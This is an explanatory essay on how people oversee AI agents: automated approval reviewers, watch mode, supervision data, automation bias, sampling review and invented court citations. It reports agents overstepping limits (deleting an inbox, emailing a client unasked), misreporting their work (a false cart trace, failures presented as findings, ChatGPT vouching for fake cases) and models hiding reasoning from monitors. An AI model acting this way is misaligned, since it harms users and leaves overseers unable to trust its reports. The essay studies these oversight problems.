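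Codex's reviewer differs from a secretary in that the user can't always overrule it. A user can approve a specific denied action for one more attempt, but that attempt goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account and can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. There can be good reasons for this, particularly in a company that doesn't want one tired employee to be able to expose its data. But it means that the model makes the decision and treats the person's approval as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can normally also approve even a high-risk action without asking the user, if it judges that the user has sufficiently authorized it.

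Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, and considers auto mode an improvement. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. On the separate problem of too many routine actions needing review, OpenAI's documentation advises users to adjust the sandbox before they teach the reviewer to approve more.

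Willison's approach is the most reliable where it is practical, because an agent that cannot reach the production database cannot delete it, whoever approves its actions. But many useful tasks require risky access, so a person or a system has to decide whether to allow each action. For routine coding, the evidence favours a second model over a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts. It doesn't show that the model is better than an owner who reads each request and knows what they wanted the agent to do, and Anthropic still recommends that kind of review for changes to live systems.

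In the strict sense, the human was in the loop only for the three actions that waited in OpenAI's snapshot, and was at most on the loop for the 713 that the automated reviewer approved. A vendor can defend using the reviewer by arguing that it catches more dangerous actions than habitual clicking does, but calling the arrangement "human in the loop" credits the person with decisions that a model made.

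## Watching an agent and stepping in

A person on the loop can stop an action that nobody asked them to approve, but the agent doesn't wait for them. They have to be watching at the right moment, recognize that something is wrong, and stop the agent before the action takes effect. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw emptying her inbox and recognized that something was wrong, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

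To prevent an error, a user has to be looking at the screen, recognize the error and stop the agent in time, so the chances multiply. Suppose a user looks at the screen half the time, recognizes 60% of the errors that appear while they are looking, and reaches the stop button in time for half of those. They prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of the errors. These numbers are invented, but a user with a working stop button and reasonable attention could easily do this badly.

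### OpenAI's watch mode

One way to improve the odds is to keep the person in front of the screen. OpenAI tried this with Operator and then with ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the run. In this mode, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation, but it did not wait for the user to make a decision.

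OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes (including failures to ask for confirmation), and users who set harmful tasks. The last is odder, because the person watching the agent is then the one who wanted the harm. Perhaps watch mode helped by preventing these users from leaving the agent to work unattended.

Watch mode responded to a user's absence, which is easier to detect than inattention. A user could stay active in the conversation without taking in what the agent was doing. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a September 2026 audit of agent controls, distinguishes between controls that are documented, those observed during action and those that change an outcome. OpenAI's system card documents watch mode. It gives test results for confirmations but none for watch mode, so it offers no evidence that watch mode changed any outcomes.

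Watch mode appears to be gone from OpenAI's current browser agent. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, although its help page still has older text that mentions watch mode. For the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI instead tells users, as of late November 2026, that a task can continue after they leave the conversation, close their computer or turn off their phone, and that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. These instructions don't mention watch mode.

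The July 2026 version could also run in the background, but it worked only on public pages, so it never reached the logged-in accounts that used to trigger watch mode. Now that the browser can sign in, an agent can work inside someone's account while they are asleep. Confirmations still protect the most consequential steps if the model triggers a confirmation.

Watching a cloud task is now optional. Users can still follow its progress in the conversation, or use the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, where the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It's easy to see why a company would want watching to be optional, since someone who has to watch an agent fill in a form saves very little time.

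### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, provides data on what people do when they have the choice. The data came from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The public API covers thousands of business customers and many kinds of agent, but there the researchers could examine only individual tool calls. They sampled 998,481 of these at random and could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude classified the data from both sources, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

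Most supervision in Claude Code is brief. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

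Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The table gives the most common reasons people interrupted Claude and the most common reasons it stopped itself, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
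|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or information for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step personally | 7% |
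| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic calls these pauses an important kind of oversight, but only the 11% that ask for approval resemble a safety check. Most of the others are requests for assistance, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The model also has to recognize its own uncertainty before it can ask a question, so the user has to notice the problems it misses.

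On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could count a customer as taking part when an agent was only sorting that customer's message. This suggests that at least about a quarter of the tool calls had nobody visibly involved, although some of Anthropic's customers may have had people review the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

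The 0.8% is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The share of agents that ever do something irreversible could be much higher, because long coding sessions, with their many repeated file edits, contribute far more tool calls than an agent that sends one email and finishes. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests, though, which would make real use look more dangerous than it was.

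### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic attributes the two trends in Claude Code to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong, and their higher interruption rate may reflect "active monitoring" by people with better instincts about when to intervene. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that their oversight included real-time monitoring, as well as setting controls in advance, planning with the agent and reviewing its work afterwards.

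But experienced users would also interrupt more if they had more to correct, even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic notes that they may be taking on harder tasks. Turning off approvals also raises the interruption rate without any increase in vigilance, because a user who once rejected a bad command at a prompt now has to interrupt Claude to reject it.

The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from the start.

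The reasons for interrupting Claude don't establish whether people were following its work. Only 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share held for experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of turns. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a person can notice a frozen program without following its work.

Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, even though these users were presumably gaining experience too. This fits the idea that interruptions depend largely on how often something goes wrong. It isn't a clean test, because the models and the product were changing and the measure is per session instead of per turn.

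Anthropic's data don't include the number of problems that nobody interrupted, so they don't show what share of problems people catch when they watch an agent. A user who interrupts 9 turns in 100 might be catching nine problems out of ten or nine out of thirty. The data do make it unlikely that experienced users simply walk away, and they support the modest claim that people shift some of their corrections from before an action to the middle of a run.

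The pattern may also be out of date. In February, Claude Code required manual approval by default, so people started by checking individual actions and could loosen the settings as they learned what Claude got wrong. Since a second model took over most approvals in August, many new users start with an agent that rarely asks for approval, before they have learned when to interrupt it. Anthropic also says software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. In fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to move from approving to watching.

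### Staying alert for rare errors

Factory operators and pilots faced this problem decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which usually includes watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Operators also lose the easy work that kept them practised and informed.

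Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible", and an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and people don't monitor a system well after it has worked for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log of the readings. Bainbridge pointed out that they could write down the numbers without noticing what they were, and a test for whether a user is active has much the same weakness.

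The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to most agent runs. The median Claude Code turn lasted less than a minute, and text and screenshots keep appearing while an agent works. An agent that works for hours, as ChatGPT Work can, is a better match because the watcher has to spot rare errors among many ordinary events.

Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine makes decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting those decisions. This problem applies fully to someone who has an agent write code they can't read, but less to someone who delegates a hotel booking to save time, since they know which dates they wanted.

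Watching an agent can also weaken the skills needed to supervise it. Operators who stop controlling an industrial plant lose practice, and may be least able to take over when a fault makes the job unusually difficult. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

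*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Better reliability may make monitoring harder, because a person who rarely sees errors has less reason to expect them.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" because people miss quiet faults. In an experiment with agents, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the faulty work when the failure was visible. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted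 it.

### What people miss in an agent's trace

To help people notice errors, many products display a trace, which includes the agent's plan, a description of each action, and sometimes screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, and all the agents' work came from Magentic-UI.

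In the first study, which used the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium ticket tasks, participants could watch the agent's browser live, read its trace and take over. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion ended in a wrong result. The aquarium task went worst, with 10 wrong answers out of 12. The agent often couldn't find the youth price, and in six attempts it estimated one. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them got to the correct answer.

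The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where different prices applied. Only two participants realized this. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right time.

A trace can also be wrong. One participant's order was supposed to include pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and the trace recorded that the agent had added all three to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Anyone supervising from the text alone would have made the same mistake.

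In the second study, participants returned to finished runs and used one of three summaries to judge whether the answers were correct. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist compared the result with the task's requirements and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and the process is mostly what people see when they watch an agent work.

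The third study was better controlled. The researchers built the checklist into the full trace, highlighted the relevant evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
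|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new design saved time but made people more confident in their mistakes. It improved accuracy by only two judgments out of 48, probably without helping people find errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra mistakes with the ordinary trace were correct answers they rejected.

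The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a real improvement. The researchers made the checklists by hand, so an automated version might do better or worse. They based the checklists on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still received a green check mark, which may explain some of the extra confidence.

People missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even though they knew they were looking for errors and spent almost four minutes on each. Some did the whole task themselves to check, which few would do at home. Someone supervising a live run would have less time for each step and wouldn't yet know the result. But they could see the browser itself and might catch a wrong click that the written trace left out.

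Some products also show the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This text can show a watcher that the agent has misread the request or intends to get around an obstacle, perhaps in time to stop it. Finding nothing alarming in the text is weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and can leave particular content out of it when told to, though the institute still considers monitoring useful.

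### One person, many agents

Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study said they would rather leave the agent running while they did something else and come back to review the work, largely because the agent was slow. But one participant found it hard to go back if they didn't check immediately, and others found the accumulated text and screenshots repetitive.

People at companies that use agents heavily can no longer watch everything the agents do. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported figures from a letter that the UK AI Security Institute's leaders addressed to the prime minister and published on 30 November 2026. Each OpenAI researcher now directs, on average, nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work per day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only reviewing that work would have about ten minutes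 for each hour of it.

In the example at the start of this section, the user looked at the agent half the time and prevented 15% of its errors. If they divide all their attention equally among ten agents, they look at each one a tenth of the time and prevent 3% of its errors. This assumes they choose at random when to look at each agent. They could do much better if something told them which agent needed attention.

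Bainbridge recommended alarms for plants with many processes, because an operator can't find the faulty part quickly without them. She also warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. For an agent, the alarm might be a failed test, a clarifying question or a warning from a second model. If two of ten agents stop, the person responsible for them can attend to only those two.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but the person then mainly sees errors that something else has already detected. When Magentic-UI couldn't find the youth price, it usually put in an estimate and completed the calculation instead of stopping to ask the user for help, so a user with nine other agents to watch would have had no particular reason to check that one.

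## Reviewing the finished work

A user who wasn't watching when the agent guessed the youth price can still look it up on the aquarium's website before leaving home. Goldman Sachs gives this kind of final-work review to "checkers". George Lee of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute told Axios that the bank uses them especially for sensitive workflows, because of "the probabilistic nature of the technology".

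Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on clients with overdue payments. The agent finds an invoice with two different due dates and emails the client to ask which is right. It then produces a report in which every name, date and amount is correct. The manager checks the figures and accepts the report, without knowing that the agent has emailed an important client about an overdue bill.

The manager did the review well, but a reviewer sees the finished product, not the steps the agent took to produce it. Rejecting the product doesn't undo those steps. If the agent had listed the email in a footnote, the manager would have known about it, but the client would still have read it.

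To prevent the harm, the company has to keep the work from taking effect until someone has reviewed it, for example by letting the agent draft emails but not send them. Programmers already work this way. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that doesn't affect the main version of the code until somebody merges it.

A reviewer who sees all of the finished work can still miss what the agent left out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examines whether weak AI reviewers can check the work of strong coding agents. The cases used to design the study included nine in which the agent had left out something the task required, and a small model that saw only the code changes accepted all nine. Providing the full record of the run doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reviewer still has to work out whether the changes cover the missing behaviour.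 The reviewer in this study was a model, but a person reading the same changes would also see only what the agent had done.

### Reading, sampling, testing and signing

A reviewer who reads everything can catch any error visible in the output, but reviewing takes longer with every page the agent produces. Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, told Axios that people should be able to verify AI's work "without losing the efficiency gains AI provides". Reading everything often erases those gains, so companies look for forms of review that take less work.

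One way to review finished work is to check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This can show that a system is making too many mistakes, but it directly protects only the people whose cases are in the sample.

Reviewers can also run tests, which compare the output with results specified in advance. Tests can cover every item and take little effort to repeat. However, they catch only the kinds of errors their author thought of, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

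An accountant, engineer or physician who signs off on work puts their name to it, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they can sign after checking every line, looking at a sample or trusting a colleague.

Developers often combine these forms according to risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at public software projects that merged some pull requests without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the shares ranged only from about 8% to 14%. Developers rely on tests to check later changes, so an error in an unreviewed test can let many others through, even though a bad test doesn't itself break the product.

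### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is running a pilot that changes from one form of review to another. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began using AI to write first-time acne prescriptions for adults there. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face and fill in their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. The pilot excludes severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system may not qualify.

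The physician's job changes as the number of patients grows:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Published accounts disagree about the timing. HealthDay reports weekly reviews for the 400 patients, then monthly spot checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

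For the first 100 patients, the review is also an approval, because the prescription does not go out until a physician has checked it. For the next 400, a physician who finds a mistake can stop the treatment, but the patient may already have started it. Once sampling begins, most prescriptions will go out without a physician checking them. Each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, according to HealthDay, although no person writes it.

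This is easier to defend because the stakes are low. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't getting the results they want move on to a clinician, according to the company's medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must notify the state of adverse events within 24 hours and must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. These checks could still miss some errors, such as a mild cream prescribed for the wrong condition, which might cause no reaction but delay the right treatment.

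### What a sample can reveal

Suppose a share *p* of the prescriptions contain an error and a physician checks *n* of them at random. Each one is free of errors with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 50 prescriptions contains at least one error about 64% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including one, the physician would need to check 149 prescriptions.

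By the same formula, if physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would make no errors in 100 patients about 5% of the time. After 500 patients without an error, the corresponding rate would be 0.6%.

These figures hold only if the physician recognizes every error. If the physician recognizes only half, the chance of finding an error in a sample of 50 falls from 64% to about 40%. Finding one error also doesn't correct the others. If Nolla issued 500 prescriptions in a month and 2% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average. The other nine patients would benefit only if somebody used that discovery to look for similar cases.

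Disagreement among reviewers can also make *p* hard to determine. In another Utah pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians are to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When they didn't, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

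Doctronic's error rate might therefore be 9% or 3%, depending on whether one physician's objection is enough to count a renewal as an error. A sample of 50 would contain at least one error 99% of the time at the higher rate and 78% of the time at the lower one. The data came from a small number of cases and the physicians' own reports, so neither rate is precise.

### Faulty advice for physicians

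Medical experiments provide the best evidence of how well reviewers recognize errors, because researchers can plant faulty advice in cases whose answers they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

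The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The gap in the three affected cases was probably about twice as large, since both groups received error-free recommendations in the other three.

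However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. Part of the gap may come from the first group not getting good advice, as well as from the errors they accepted. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course made physicians more careful. It does show that physicians still made many errors after 20 hours of training.

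In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by asking physicians to answer before they saw any advice. The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

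In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive sources. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, links to sources are supposed to make errors easier to catch, but physicians who thought they saw support in a source usually gave up a correct answer. They also had an advantage over most reviewers of finished work, because they had already worked out their own answers.

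An older experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found larger losses. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

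*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. That percentage covers all observations, including those where the AI was right. Counted the same way, Chanda and colleagues' 23 harmful changes come to 3.1% of 736 decisions. The lower rate could mean that the pathologists were more vigilant or that the AI misled them less often. The overall rate matters to patients, but measuring how well people catch errors requires counting only the cases where the AI was wrong.

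Better warnings can help people review AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. Three other language models produced the ratings, so in effect the physicians had AI help with their review. The trial tested the two kinds of warning together, so it can't show which one worked.

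### Code that nobody reviewed

In software, Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026). Some developers may have read the code before submitting it without leaving a record, but the figure is too high to support the idea that a second person routinely checks agents' work. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of projects merging all their agent-written pull requests without review fell steadily.

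When people do review agents' code, they seem to take it seriously. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found more comments on pull requests from four of the five agents it studied, even though developers merged all five agents' work faster. The extra discussion could reflect closer attention or more problems in the code.

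An eye-tracking experiment helps separate these explanations. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four files in which some passages were labelled as AI-generated. People had written all the code, and each passage had the label for some participants but not others. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but the pattern of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change.

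The label alone therefore made reviewers spend more time. The researchers didn't measure whether the reviewers also found more bugs. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident, which suggests that extra time may not be enough.

### Invented court cases

Some of the clearest examples of failed review come from law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and received several court decisions that didn't exist. He asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

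Work can go unchecked even when several people handle it, as happened in *Lacey v. State Farm* in 2025. One lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had helped produce it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or almost persuaded him, until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

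A California appeals court fined another lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his own draft and hadn't read the result before filing it.

These cases show that a lawyer can sign work that nobody has reviewed. Anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered in minutes that the cited cases were invented, so the lawyers missed the errors because they hadn't checked, not because they lacked expertise. These incidents don't show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because errors caught by a careful check don't cause a scandal.

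### Errors that take a minute and errors that take the whole job

A legal brief can also contain errors that are much harder to catch. A reviewer can find an invented quotation by opening the decision and searching for the words, but they have to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the argument. They may have to do the legal research again to discover that the brief overlooks a more important decision on the other side.

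The effort needed to check finished work depends on what would prove it wrong. A reviewer can disprove "this case exists" with one search, but must search widely to confirm "no other case contradicts this." A scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem with an AI reviewer's claim that some research code lacked a necessary check. The claim seemed correct, but the scientist hadn't read all the code and couldn't be certain that the check wasn't somewhere else.

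Reviewers can check for some errors quickly only if they have the right tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which GPT-5.5 was asked to design a building. The agent used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. Anyone who inspected the model in the right software could have discovered this, but a client who looked only at the picture would have had no reason to suspect it.

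A developer can make some of the harder checks easier by requiring the agent to provide evidence with its answer, such as the spreadsheet that produced a sum or the exact passage that supports a claim. The dermatology experiment showed that the reviewer still has to read that evidence critically. The sources attached to a report also won't show which sources the agent missed.

### When review saves time

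Delegating a task saves time if the user can explain it, check the result and repair any mistakes in less time than it would take to do the work. Suppose the task takes *T* minutes to do by hand, *I* minutes to explain and *R* minutes to review. If there is a chance *q* that the result needs repairs, and these take *F* minutes, delegation saves time on average when

*I* + *R* + *q* × *F* < *T*.

For a task that takes an hour by hand, a user might spend five minutes on the instructions and 15 on the review. If the user has to redo three results in ten from scratch, that adds an average of 18 minutes per task. The total is 38 minutes, a saving of 22. But if the only reliable way to check the result is to redo the whole task, the review alone takes an hour, and delegation loses time even when the agent makes no mistakes.

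The formula leaves out errors that the reviewer misses, so a careless review always looks efficient. A user can shorten *R* to two minutes by reading only the conclusion, and will seem to save time until somebody discovers a mistake the user missed.

Measured times do not show that language models consistently save physicians time. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each case, and those without it spent 565. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that neither this difference nor the two-point difference in diagnostic scores was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. These physicians were solving cases with help instead of reviewing finished reports,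 so their times include much more than checking.

The evaluator METR measured review time more directly in a software experiment published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the result shows that delegating work takes time for prompting and waiting as well as for review.

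Developers already spent 10% to 15% of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). If agents doubled the amount of code and review took the same time per line, that share would double too. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that, among pull requests that got a decision, the median wait was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. Because a pull request can wait hours for a review that takes minutes, these figures don't show how much reading took place.

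Review may also be a poor use of an expert's time if the expert doesn't improve the result. In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, while access to the model barely helped physicians. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses but didn't automatically outperform the AI alone. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily improve the work. But both trials used written cases with the relevant facts already selected, so they don't show that a clinic could do without the physician.

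### What Epoch AI's graders found

Experts can also find problems that automated tests miss, if they have time to look. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

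The graders found that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These faults are hard to detect automatically because a report can emphasize the wrong thing even when every sentence in it is true.

The previous round, in October, tested earlier models and produced an error that only an informed reader would catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have learned something false about the models. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the failures were real. The reviewer had to recognize that the output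 limit had caused them.

In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a graph with so much information that its point was unclear. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Someone could fix the graph quickly after seeing the problem, but the faulty experiment had to be run again.

The two leading models in October also scored 65%. The score is the share of grading criteria that a result met, not the share of work it saved, and the criteria it met may have been the easy ones. Hong and colleagues note that an employee who submitted any of these results would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. Someone still has to find the faults, which aren't marked, and then fix them.

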